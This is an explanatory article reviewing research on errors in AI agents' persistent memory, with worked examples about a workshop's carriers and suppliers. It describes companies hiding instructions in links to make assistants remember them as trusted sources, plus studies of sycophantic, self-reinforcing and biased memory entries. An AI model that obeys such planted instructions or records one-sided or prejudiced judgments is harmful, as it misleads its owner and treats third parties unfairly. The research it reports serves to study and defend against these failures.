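The messages were artificial, but the researchers also used LoCoMo, the set of long conversations between people on which Hindsight was tested. They tested a filter that estimates which person a name refers to, based on who the user is writing to, whom that person is associated with and who came up recently. It reduced mix-ups in the artificial messages but couldn't distinguish two LoCoMo speakers with the same name. A stricter filter, which keeps only facts about the person the user is writing to, can remove the ambiguity, but it can also discard facts about third parties, which an agent that books carriers needs.

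When a system stores a new fact, it also has to decide which older fact, if any, the new one replaces. Deng and Sinchaisri tested four language models on this step. The models caught nearly all the updates but occasionally merged facts about different things, which can take a correct, current fact out of use. A mix-up in retrieval can also produce a false entry later. If the agent reads about the ruined oak while booking a carrier and notes that it "avoided Corvane Freight because of water damage", the damage is now recorded under the wrong company's name.

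The model can also misidentify a person. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether models recognise people from their names alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of made-up names. These claims came from the model weights, and the study didn't involve persistent memory. But an agent that writes a page on a new supplier's account manager could add details that are invented or belong to someone else.

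### The two Jeffery Battles

A case of mistaken identity led to a lawsuit against Microsoft. Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches at an aeronautical university and runs a business as "the Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name differs only in the order of two letters, was convicted after trying to join the Taliban shortly after the September 11 attacks.

In 2023, while promoting his autobiography, the professor found that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was describing the two men as one person. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) quotes Bing's text from the professor's complaint. The text accurately describes his company, military service and degrees, then continues, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". It included a link to a Wikipedia page about the other man.

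The professor says he reported the error to Microsoft several times. According to his complaint, the false results sometimes disappeared, then came back at different web addresses or in different places. He says he stopped marketing his book and his business, and feared that the authorities might detain him by mistake. He sued in July 2023. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration without deciding whether Microsoft had defamed him.

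Browning calls this "libel by juxtaposition", because each statement is true of one of the two men and becomes false only when the text combines them. The error is hard to catch because someone who checked the professor's degrees and then the prison sentence would find good sources for both. The mistake is that "Battle" refers to a different person in the second half of the text.

Bing combined the two men in its search results, and the complaint doesn't involve an agent with persistent memory. But an agent that stores information about people also has to decide whether two records refer to the same person, which is called entity resolution. The men's names are almost identical, while a career in aviation and a terrorism conviction have little in common, so a system that gave most weight to names could make the same mistake. The professor would have been less likely to discover the error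 in an agent's memory than in search results for his own name.

Companies can face similar errors. Browning also describes a complaint in which the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that Google's AI named it as a defendant in a real lawsuit. Minnesota's attorney general had brought that case against other solar companies.

### One side of a dispute

Suppose the workshop's owner tells the agent, "Mara Lind lied to me about the delay." The agent stores "Mara Lind lied about the delay." By HaluMem's standard this entry would be correct, because the test compares entries with the conversation, not with what happened. Lind may have passed on in good faith what the depot told her, but the agent can't tell, because it wasn't on that phone call and nobody has asked her.

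The agent has good reasons to take its owner's word. The owner is usually honest, often knows more than anyone else the agent can ask, and shouldn't have to prove each complaint before getting help. A human assistant would probably believe the owner too. But an owner who wants a refund has a reason to exaggerate, and even an honest owner knows only part of what happened.

A simple improvement would be to store "The owner says that Mara Lind lied." One step in Hindsight's extraction process works out who did or said what, which could preserve that attribution. Its skepticism setting helps less because it applies when the agent forms an opinion, and by then extraction may already have recorded the accusation as a fact about the world.

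Language models also tend to agree with the people they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for it in agents with memory. Across Mem0, A-Mem and a third system, LightMem, 61–62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the memory it needed, but this varied with the task. When memory conflicted with other evidence, A-Mem mostly failed after retrieving the relevant entry, while LightMem mostly failed to retrieve it at all. This suggests that storing Lind's explanation wouldn't guarantee that an agent would consider it fairly, but the figures don't measure how often an agent records its owner's version of a quarrel as fact.

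The agent's own replies are another source of one-sided entries. In some of the HaluMem conversations, the assistant mentions something false and the user neither confirms nor corrects it. On the shorter version of the test, the products stored between 19% and 55% of these remarks. The remarks were about the user's life, but a polite reply about someone else could be stored in the same way. If the agent answers the owner's complaint with "That does sound dishonest" and the owner moves on to the next order, the agent may record "dishonest" in Lind's file.

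Researchers have begun to build tests that include conflicting sources. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) includes 227 cases in which two or more sources disagree. In eight of them, a source has an incentive that may bias its claim, and in 15 the information is about the wrong person or company. These counts reflect the benchmark's design and don't measure how common such conflicts are. An agent that handles a business's complaints and refunds would routinely encounter sources with something to gain.

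### Planted praise

Some companies have tried to get favourable claims about themselves into AI assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different hidden instructions written for this purpose, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Most told the assistant to remember a company or its website as a trusted source or an authority. The most aggressive contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember. The companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

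These instructions were attempts to put judgments directly into memory. The label "unreliable" was based on at least one late delivery, whereas "trusted source" would be stored without any event to support it. If the owner later asked for a supplier recommendation, they might receive the company's opinion of itself as the agent's own judgment.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many changed an assistant's memory or how many purchases followed. It says the effect varied between assistants, and over time as companies improved their defences. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported earlier could no longer be reproduced in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. Microsoft sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the threat, but that is no reason to doubt the count.

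All the cases Microsoft describes involve praise, but praise can still hurt a competitor. An agent that remembers one carrier as the best choice may never ask Corvane for a price, and Corvane would then lose the work even though the agent's memory contains nothing negative about it.

Planted accusations would be more harmful, and a rival would have an obvious motive to plant them. Microsoft's findings include no example, but they suggest an indirect way for accusations to get into memory. Many of the websites that asked assistants to trust them also had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what visitors write there. The assistant could then treat an anonymous comment accusing Corvane of losing pallets as coming from a trusted source, even if the site's owners had wanted only to promote themselves.

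## Why a mistaken judgment persists

The workshop's agent judged Corvane Freight unreliable after one late delivery. If that judgment is wrong, two feedback loops can still make it persist. In the first, the agent stops booking Corvane, so it never records the on-time deliveries that would show the mistake. In the second, the judgment affects the agent's actions, and a model later draws the same judgment from the record of those actions, even if the owner has deleted the original. Neither loop always occurs, and several experiments from 2026 give some idea of when they do.

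### A dropped carrier can't improve its record

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the first loop the hot stove effect. They modelled learners that repeat whatever has worked before. Such a learner gives up an option that starts badly, and then cannot find out that the option was better than it looked. This biases the learner against options that first appear worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

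Suppose a carrier delivers on time 90% of the time, but the agent doesn't know this. The agent starts from a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every on-time rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s on-time deliveries out of n orders, its estimate of the carrier's reliability is:

estimate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The agent checks the estimate after every order and drops any carrier below 60%. The first two orders can go three ways:

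| Deliveries so far | Estimate | Decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 1/3 | Drop | 0.10 |
| On time, then late | 1/2 | Drop | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| On time twice | 3/4 | Keep | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The agent therefore drops 19% of these good carriers within two orders. The rest are fairly safe, because a late third delivery lowers the estimate only to 3/5, which is just enough for the carrier to stay. Even if the agent kept ordering forever, the share it dropped would rise only to about 22%, so most of the wrongful rejections happen in the first two orders.

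A carrier that was late on its first order would need two on-time deliveries to bring its estimated on-time rate back to 3/5. If its true rate is 90%, there is an 81% chance that both would arrive on time. But the agent never places those orders, so the estimate stays at 1/3.

Errors in a carrier's favour don't last as long, because the agent keeps booking the carrier and usually sees enough late deliveries to correct its estimate. Suppose another carrier is late 60% of the time but delivers its first order on time. The agent's estimate is 2/3, so it books the carrier again. The second delivery has a 60% chance of being late, which would lower the estimate to 1/2 and lead the agent to stop booking the carrier. By the tenth order, the agent will have dropped about 95% of carriers like this one.

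The agent's arithmetic is correct, and its rule may suit the workshop. If on-time rates really were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, carriers that were late on their first order would, on average, deliver only a third of their later orders on time. With plenty of other carriers to choose from, the workshop loses little by dropping them all, though the good carriers among them miss out on its orders.

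Waiting longer before judging would help, but the agent would place more orders with bad carriers. If it decided only after five orders, it would drop about 8% of the good carriers. It would also give five orders to every carrier with a 40% on-time rate, and on average three of those would arrive late. Denrell and March found the same trade-off more generally. Learners that adapt slowly or remember less reliably are fairer to options that start badly, but they stay longer with options that are bad. This matters for persistent memory because a human buyer might forget about 3 March and try Corvane again the following year, while an agent's entry can last as long as its owner keeps the system.

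Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias against a seemingly inferior option remains even if a learner chooses it less often rather than avoiding it altogether. If the workshop's agent used Corvane only in weeks when every other carrier was full, it would still learn about Corvane more slowly than about the carriers it preferred.

People judge each other under similar conditions. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) starts from the fact that people usually see more of those they like. A bad first impression reduces contact, so it lasts longer than a good one, except between people who have to meet anyway. How often people meet can therefore affect how they rate each other. Denrell offers this as one explanation for negative views of people outside one's own group. By the same reasoning, a carrier would get a second chance after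 a late delivery if it were the only one serving the workshop's street. Corvane has competitors, so it would not. Mara Lind would not get one either, because an agent that never writes to her again can't learn that she usually solves problems quickly.

These are mathematical models and a theory about human impressions. They apply to an AI agent only if one bad result is enough to change its next choice.

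### When bad luck becomes a lesson

The experiments that test this, and the others in the rest of this section, use office tasks, text games and factual questions. None of them has an agent judge a person or company it deals with, so applying their results to Corvane or Lind is an inference. Success or failure in a game is also clear, whereas a late delivery can have several causes, and the people involved may disagree about them.

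*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models turn a chance failure into advice against a good tool. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each with two tools that did the same job. In a log of at least 180 runs of each tool, one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed because of a temporary fault. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from a published memory method called ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the earlier result and the lesson, then chose a tool for the next run.

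Across 11 models, fresh sessions that read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, they did so 0.4% of the time, even though they saw the same log and knew about the same failure. But the lesson had little effect by itself. When sessions read it after a report that the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

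Lucky successes had almost no effect on later choices. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the agent chose it again in 0.4% of sessions with the lesson, compared with 0.3% of sessions with the irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests, but has not tested, that the instructions for writing lessons may explain why good luck had less effect than bad luck. After a failure, ReasoningBank instructs the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something was wrong with the choice. An agent that writes notes about a supplier only when the supplier fails would have a similar bias.

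Some of these choices were reasonable, because a recent failure could be a sign that the tool was broken, just as a late lorry could be a sign that a carrier has lost its drivers. In half of the tasks, though, the log included a statement that failures were independent, so one failure gave no reason to expect another. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those tasks and about 18 points in the rest.

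The models also differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 27.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In a lesson about a failed shipping tool, Opus wrote, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Qwen wrote in one lesson to try the other backup tool when the first one fails. This was sensible within a single run, but in a fresh session Qwen applied it to the next run and started with the worse tool. An agent could similarly read an entry such as "use another carrier if Corvane is late" as "use another carrier".

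Two changes to the writing instructions helped. When Nakayashiki told models to judge a decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, the average fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. A single instruction for both successes and failures, with an explicit option to change nothing, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much, which went from 16.9% to 18.4% with the first and 15.2% with the second. Every failure in the study was temporary, so it's unclear whether these instructions would also stop a model from learning that a tool had really broken.

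The fresh sessions could check the lesson against hundreds of past runs, but the workshop has only one order with Corvane, and its agent has no log to check the word "unreliable" against. Nakayashiki didn't test sessions without the log, but a lesson would probably influence them more.

### How a deleted judgment can return

Suppose the agent has stored the judgment "Corvane is unreliable" and passes over Corvane for six bookings because of it, noting each time that it chose a more dependable carrier. Then the owner reads Corvane's explanation about the wrong address and deletes the judgment. The notes on the six bookings are still in memory, and a model that reviews them for lessons could easily conclude again that Corvane is less dependable than its rivals, even though Corvane has made no more deliveries.

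*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. It distinguishes trajectories, the records of what an agent did and observed, from abstractions, the rules and summaries a model draws from those records. A faulty abstraction can cause damage directly whenever the agent retrieves it. It can also shape new trajectories, from which a model may draw the same faulty abstraction again. Deleting the original abstraction doesn't change those trajectories or any other entries a model has already derived from them.

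They break one turn of this loop into three probabilities. The first, q, is the chance that the records a model reads include some that the agent produced with a faulty rule in its context. The second, α, is the chance that the model then writes another faulty rule. The third, η, is the chance that the system stores it. The probability of all three is:

q × α × η

If the three were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, for example, the loop would complete 18% of the times a model drew a new rule. The formula shows where one could break the loop, but not that errors grow over time. The owner could keep the six bookings away from the model that writes rules, which would make q zero. Or the system could store no new rules about carriers, which would make η zero.

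Wang and colleagues tested different kinds of memory on three standard sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game, an agent does household jobs such as heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. In WebShop, it has to find a product in a simulated online shop, and in ScienceWorld it does primary-school science tasks. Three models each did ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, updating their memory as they went. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it hadn't practised.

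The table shows the percentage of test tasks that agents completed after the tenth round, averaged over three repetitions. Reflexion is an earlier method in which an agent writes comments on its failed attempts. Anti-Persistence, the method Wang and colleagues propose, keeps the records and discards the conclusions.

| Model and tasks | Reflexion | Records only | Conclusions only | Both | Anti-Persistence |
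|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | **54.7** |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | **46.3** |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | **30.6** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | **96.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | **54.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | **52.6** |
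| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | **98.0** | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | **53.3** |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | **56.3** | 54.1 |

Adding conclusions to the records made results worse in seven of the nine comparisons. With Llama on ScienceWorld, the agent completed 7.2% of the tasks when it kept both records and conclusions, and 9.4% when it had no memory. The two exceptions both involved Gemma, which performed best of the three models when none had memory. Better models may write conclusions more worth keeping, but three models are too few to be sure.

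Regularly deleting the worst conclusions didn't solve the problem. The researchers also tested a version of AutoRefine, which scores stored rules by how often they accompany success and removes the weakest. In seven of the nine settings, it did no better than the agent that kept all its conclusions. AutoRefine also searches memory differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion.

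Stored mistakes would lower the scores even if they never led to new ones, so none of this proves that they do. For more direct evidence, Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of stored rules. They flagged a rule if agents that had retrieved it did at least 5 percentage points worse on the test tasks than agents that hadn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points for Llama on ALFWorld.

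The pattern fits error reproduction, but task difficulty could also explain it. Agents will fail at difficult tasks whatever rules they retrieve, which makes every rule connected with those tasks look bad. The paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group, and it states that the figures can't establish cause and effect. Error reproduction is therefore plausible, but even in games the evidence for it is only suggestive.

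### Keeping records and discarding conclusions

Anti-Persistence still lets a model draw conclusions, but only for the current task. When a task arrives, the system looks up which approach has worked on similar tasks. It can show the agent the old records, or have a model turn them into a pattern to copy, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. Once the task is over, the system saves what happened and deletes any advice the model wrote. An agent that worked this way would read Corvane's delivery records before each booking, form a view of the carrier, make the booking and discard the view.

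The best evidence for the method comes from an otherwise identical version that saved the advice. Saving it lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen's success rates fell less, from 96.0% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% on WebShop. Wang and colleagues didn't report this comparison for Gemma, which had gained from keeping conclusions.

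Although Anti-Persistence rereads old records, it made the fewest model calls per task, on average, of the four memory designs compared. It doesn't need to read the whole history. On ALFWorld, Qwen did best when it retrieved up to five records at a time (96.0%), and worse with one (86.0%) or ten (91.3%). A workshop with years of delivery records might also need only a few relevant ones, although five records could easily mislead it about a carrier that is late one time in ten.

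Two smaller experiments point to different conclusions. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules, one correct and one wrong, for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Qwen's success rate was 23% with no rules, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The correct rules helped much more than the wrong ones hurt, so an agent that discards every conclusion may lose a lot.

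In the second experiment, GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before the system stored it. On WebShop, this raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only conclusions. But when the researchers permanently added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. A rule that is sound in general can still be wrong for a particular task. The paper gives no margins of error for either experiment.

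Records can also perpetuate mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that leaving a failed command and its error message in an agent's history made all six models it tested more likely to write the same command again. In 19% of cases, the agent reproduced the failed command exactly, which it had never done before seeing it fail. The main cause was the presence of the command's text, which outweighed whatever the models learned from the error message. A record's wording can also preserve an old judgment, such as the phrase "more dependable" used for other carriers in the workshop's booking notes.

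Anti-Persistence also does nothing about the avoidance loop. If the workshop's only record of Corvane is one late delivery, an agent that discards its conclusion after every booking can reach the same conclusion at the next. It could at least take the wrong address into account if the records mentioned it. But only another order could show how well Corvane usually performs.

### Errors that survive rewriting

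Some agents keep a single running summary and rewrite it after every step. They could fix a mistake in any rewrite, but they don't always do so. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces two false claims through one agent's summary in a text game. The summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance. The game then reported that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot.

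The game kept reporting that the pot was empty, but the false claim stayed in the summary through several more rewrites. The claim then became vague and finally disappeared, but no version of the summary recorded that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the summary's record of the agent's location, which had been corrected, became wrong again.

Choi and colleagues chose this case after looking at the results, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. It also shows why an owner can't assume that a mistake has been corrected just because its wording is gone from the agent's memory. The model might drop "unreliable" from a summary of carriers just to save space. If the summary didn't record that the workshop had supplied the wrong address, the model could conclude again from the delivery date that the carrier was unreliable.

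Choi and colleagues also compared four ways of training a small model to write better summaries. The best method trained the model to predict a reward signal based on progress in the game, which raised the agents' average score on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. Training the model to match the meaning of a reference summary lowered the score to 40.9. These scores don't show whether the summaries became more accurate, because an agent can do a task well with a false claim in memory if the task doesn't depend on that claim. The researchers didn't count how many errors remained under each method.

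### When a memory corrects itself

False entries don't always prevail over true ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that repeatedly answers the same question about a figure for an invented company and stores its answers. Its memory began with ten records, nine of which gave a false figure that differed from the true one by one digit. At each of 150 steps, the system picked eight records at random, asked the model for the figure, and saved the answer as a new record, without ever deleting any.

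The experiment included 44 runs with each of five fairly small models. In 173 of the 220 runs, the memory ended up mostly false. Most of the others ended with mostly true records, and very few ended in between. The false figure prevailed in 68% of the runs with Gemma-3-27B and in all of those with Qwen3-8B.

Two of Gemma's runs show that similar starts can lead to opposite outcomes. In both, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run it still gave the true figure, and it went on to do so in 148 of its 150 answers. In the other it repeated the false figure, and did so 146 times.

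Chen and colleagues describe the process with a simple formula. If f is the share of false records, n is the number of records and γ is the probability that the model gives a false answer, the expected change in f at each step is:

(γ − f) / n

If nine out of ten records are false and the model gives a false answer 80% of the time, the share of false records should fall by about one percentage point at the next step. This share can therefore start to fall even when the model is usually wrong, as long as the model is wrong less often than its records are. Four of the five models met this condition at the start. Most of their runs still ended badly, because the formula describes the average and chance strongly affected the first few steps. In an initial set of 15 runs, the researchers could predict 12 of the outcomes from the state of the memory after two steps, and their predictions were no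 better at step 30.

Early corrections worked best for the same reason. The researchers replaced 15 of the 150 answers with the true figure. When they did this at the beginning, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 33% when they spread the corrections evenly and 40% when they left them until the end. Without corrections, the share was 47% in this smaller set of runs. The three schedules ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the test with 220 runs for each.

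One safeguard was a filter that let in only answers agreeing with the majority of existing records. It helped or did no harm when the memory began mostly true, but when the memory began mostly false, it made things worse by rejecting corrections, and every model's memory ended up 99.3% false. Labelling records with their source made no difference unless the labels helped distinguish true records from false ones. For the workshop, this means an agent shouldn't treat five notes calling Corvane unreliable as strong evidence if it wrote all five itself, or if other agents repeated its first one.

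A more capable model wasn't necessarily safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, ended all 20 of its runs with a mostly false memory. Prior knowledge helped. When the researchers tested real facts, such as capital cities, and showed models only false records, the models repeated the false answer 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. A model probably learned nothing about Mara Lind in training, so the test with the invented company is closer to her case.

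Even the badly contaminated memories still contained the truth. In a separate test of memories that were at least half false, the researchers asked each question eight times, with a new random selection of records each time. The true answer appeared at least once in eight attempts 38 percentage points more often, on average, than it did in a single attempt. An owner who asks an agent about a supplier several times and gets different answers therefore has a good reason to check the underlying records.

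These results depend on how the agent searches its memory. Replacing random selection with search by meaning, which most products use, changed the share of captured runs by 50 percentage points in one condition. The experiment also guaranteed that at least one true record stayed in memory and that the agent kept returning to the question. Corvane has neither advantage if its explanation never reaches the agent and the agent never considers the company for another booking. If the explanation arrives, it should help Corvane more in April, when memory holds one or two entries about the late delivery, than in December, after the agent has recorded eight months of reasons for choosing someone else.

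## Which people and companies are judged unfairly

An agent might call Corvane Freight unreliable after one late delivery but excuse a famous carrier for the same delay. This difference can come from the model weights, which hold associations between names and qualities, or from persistent memory, which stores the owner's remarks and past choices. A few experiments test agents with memory. The rest of the evidence, including everything on companies, comes from models that read a résumé, a question or a product page and answer immediately.

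### When an owner's prejudice reaches the memory

Suppose the workshop's owner asks the agent for help with a spreadsheet and grumbles that older drivers never learn the delivery app. The owner names nobody, but if the agent stores the remark, it could later count against a 58-year-old who applies for a job.

*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users who asked exam questions over 100 turns. In up to 30% of turns, another model rewrote the question so that the user revealed a prejudice while still asking an answerable question. The prejudice appeared as a complaint about a bad experience, patronising concern or a supposed statistical fact. The agent stored each question with the answer it had given. The researchers tested six models with each of three memory systems: Mem0, LangMem and Letta, which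 grew out of MemGPT.

Every 20 turns, the conversation paused and the agent had to make decisions from a benchmark of 3,776 scenarios, such as predicting a salary or rating how well someone would fit into a team. The scenarios cover race, gender, income, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. Within a matched set, only one of these characteristics changes and the qualifications stay the same. The agent could consult its memory during the tests but stored nothing from them.

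Each decision produces a score from 0 to 100. The benchmark's measure of unfairness is the spread of the average scores across groups:

GBV = √[ ((s₁ − m)² + (s₂ − m)² + … + (s_K − m)²) / K ]

Here K is the number of groups, s₁ to s_K are their average scores, and m is the mean of those averages. GBV stands for Generalized Bias Variance, although the square root makes it a standard deviation. If three groups average 70, 64 and 61, the mean is 65 and the differences from it are 5, −1 and −4. The squares of these differences average 14, so the GBV is √14, or about 3.7. An agent that treated all three groups alike would score 0. Because the differences are squared, favouring a disadvantaged group raises the GBV as much as penalising one.

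The spread between groups' scores generally grew as prejudiced remarks built up in memory. When 30% of questions carried a prejudice, the spread for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0 rose by 5.65 points between the start and turn 80, the largest increase in the paper's tables. Before the model had any memory, its group scores had an average spread of about 7.2 points, so memory increased the existing bias by roughly three-quarters.

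Ma and colleagues also injected one kind of prejudice at a time to see whether it would affect decisions in other domains. The spread increased in about 70% of these pairings. Random changes would increase it about half the time, so the tendency is real but far from universal. Remarks that poor people are unreliable repeatedly went with larger penalties for racial minorities in hiring decisions. Remarks about age made the agent much harsher on older people but often reduced other biases. The researchers suggest this was because the remarks emphasised speed and efficiency, which drew attention away from characteristics such as religion, but they didn't test this explanation.

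Drift also varied by model. Two closed models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, barely drifted even when prejudiced remarks were frequent. Claude 3 Haiku, also closed, drifted by only 0.23 points with Letta but by 2.43 with LangMem, slightly more than DeepSeek did with the same memory system. Llama-3.2-3B, by far the smallest model, drifted less than the large open models. Ma and colleagues think this is because it was less able to pick up cues from its context, which would also make it worse at using a fair correction.

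None of the six models was among the strongest by the end of 2026, and few owners would voice a prejudice in three requests out of ten. The experiment therefore shows how stored remarks can affect decisions about strangers, but its figures don't predict how much a current product's decisions would drift. Newer systems still warrant caution because memory seems to make models agree with users more. *Recalling Too Well* compared three memory products with ordinary chat history and found that models with memory were two to four times as sycophantic on scientific questions and sided with users more often on moral ones.

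### Warning labels on memories

One of the two remedies Ma and colleagues tried was a standing instruction to be neutral and judge people on merit. It helped only a little. With LangMem, it reduced DeepSeek's drift from 2.31 to 2.21 points. The agent sometimes overcompensated in favour of marginalised groups, which also counts as bias under their measure.

The other remedy, Dynamic Memory Tagging, uses a second model with no memory of its own as an auditor. When the auditor detects possible bias in an entry, it attaches a warning that gives the type and direction of the bias and may suggest how to correct for it. The agent then reads the entry together with the warning. The table shows how much the spread had increased by turn 80 with no remedy and with each of two auditors.

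| Agent and memory | No tagging | Llama-3.2-3B as auditor | DeepSeek-V3.1 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The stronger auditor cut the drift by 43% to 55% in all six settings, but the weak one increased it in three. Llama had resisted the prejudiced remarks when it made the decisions, but as an auditor it couldn't reliably identify them.

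According to the abstract and introduction, the system tags an interaction before storing it. The method section, however, describes an auditor that inspects entries after retrieval, and the auditor's instructions refer to a "retrieved memory fragment". The experiment therefore supports tagging at retrieval. Tagging at retrieval works on old entries, but it leaves the original remark unlabelled in memory. If another model later condensed the owner's complaints into "older staff struggle with technology", it would work from the unlabelled text.

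### When past choices become a preference

An agent can also pick up a bias from an owner who never says anything prejudiced. In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) built a recruitment agent whose memory held simulated recruiters' earlier shortlists. GPT-4.1 summarised these shortlists and used the summary to rank 20 new candidates.

In the clearest test, the researchers gave the agent a list of ten men and ten women to rank. They measured each group's share of attention, counting first place twice as much as third. Men started with just over half. After the agent's ranking, they had 58% if the recruiter had previously chosen a man and 40% if the recruiter had chosen a woman.

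The gap was much wider, 69% against 21%, when the agent also used its memory to write the search for candidates. Part of that gap came from the professions, because the simulation used each profession's gender mix to set the chance that an earlier choice was a man or a woman. But 60.5% of the agent's search instructions mentioned a gender preference, which suggests that the agent had turned a pattern in past choices into a requirement.

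Removing explicit gender markers from the biographies and the memory narrowed the gap to 56% versus 40%, although words such as "actress", "waitress" and "priest" remained. A list of earlier hires contains nothing offensive for a safety filter to block, and *Memories That Discriminate* warns that such filters may miss when an agent interprets a memory in a biased way if the memory itself contains no stereotypes.

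This kind of memory can be useful because recruiters have legitimate preferences that they don't spell out. Gharat and colleagues found that candidates chosen with memory resembled the recruiter's earlier picks more closely than those chosen without it (a similarity of 0.52 versus 0.41). But an agent scores well on this test by repeating past choices, whether those choices reflected skill or gender.

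### One failure and a whole group

A single unlucky result can make a model judge a group that it has no history with. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses invented groups, so the models couldn't have learned stereotypes about them in training. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones*, describes a task in which a model advises a mayor who has to fill 20 jobs, from doctor to janitor, with people from four groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Everyone is equally likely to succeed. In Flanagan's example, one Aima candidate fails as a doctor by chance, and the model starts steering other Aima candidates towards lower-status work.

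The models ended up giving different groups different kinds of jobs, and were less fair than the human participants. Larger and newer models were less fair than smaller and older ones. According to Tech Brew, the newest models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers thought that capable models drew "more precise inferences" from a few results.

This seems to conflict with *Lessons from Luck*, in which some of the strongest models never abandoned the better tool because of one chance failure. But those models had a long log to check, while the mayor's adviser, like the workshop's agent, had only a few results. If the workshop's agent stores "small carriers are risky" after 3 March, the next small carrier to offer a quote will be penalized for a delivery it had nothing to do with.

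### What a name changes in hiring

Hiring studies have far more data, but they test what a model decides in a single session. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) matched pairs of invented applicants to about 6,000 real job adverts. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, and 14 models gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to call each one back.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A large field experiment with human recruiters had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

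The direction of a bias can change from one model to the next. Even if a new model is fairer, it may inherit notes written by a more biased one.

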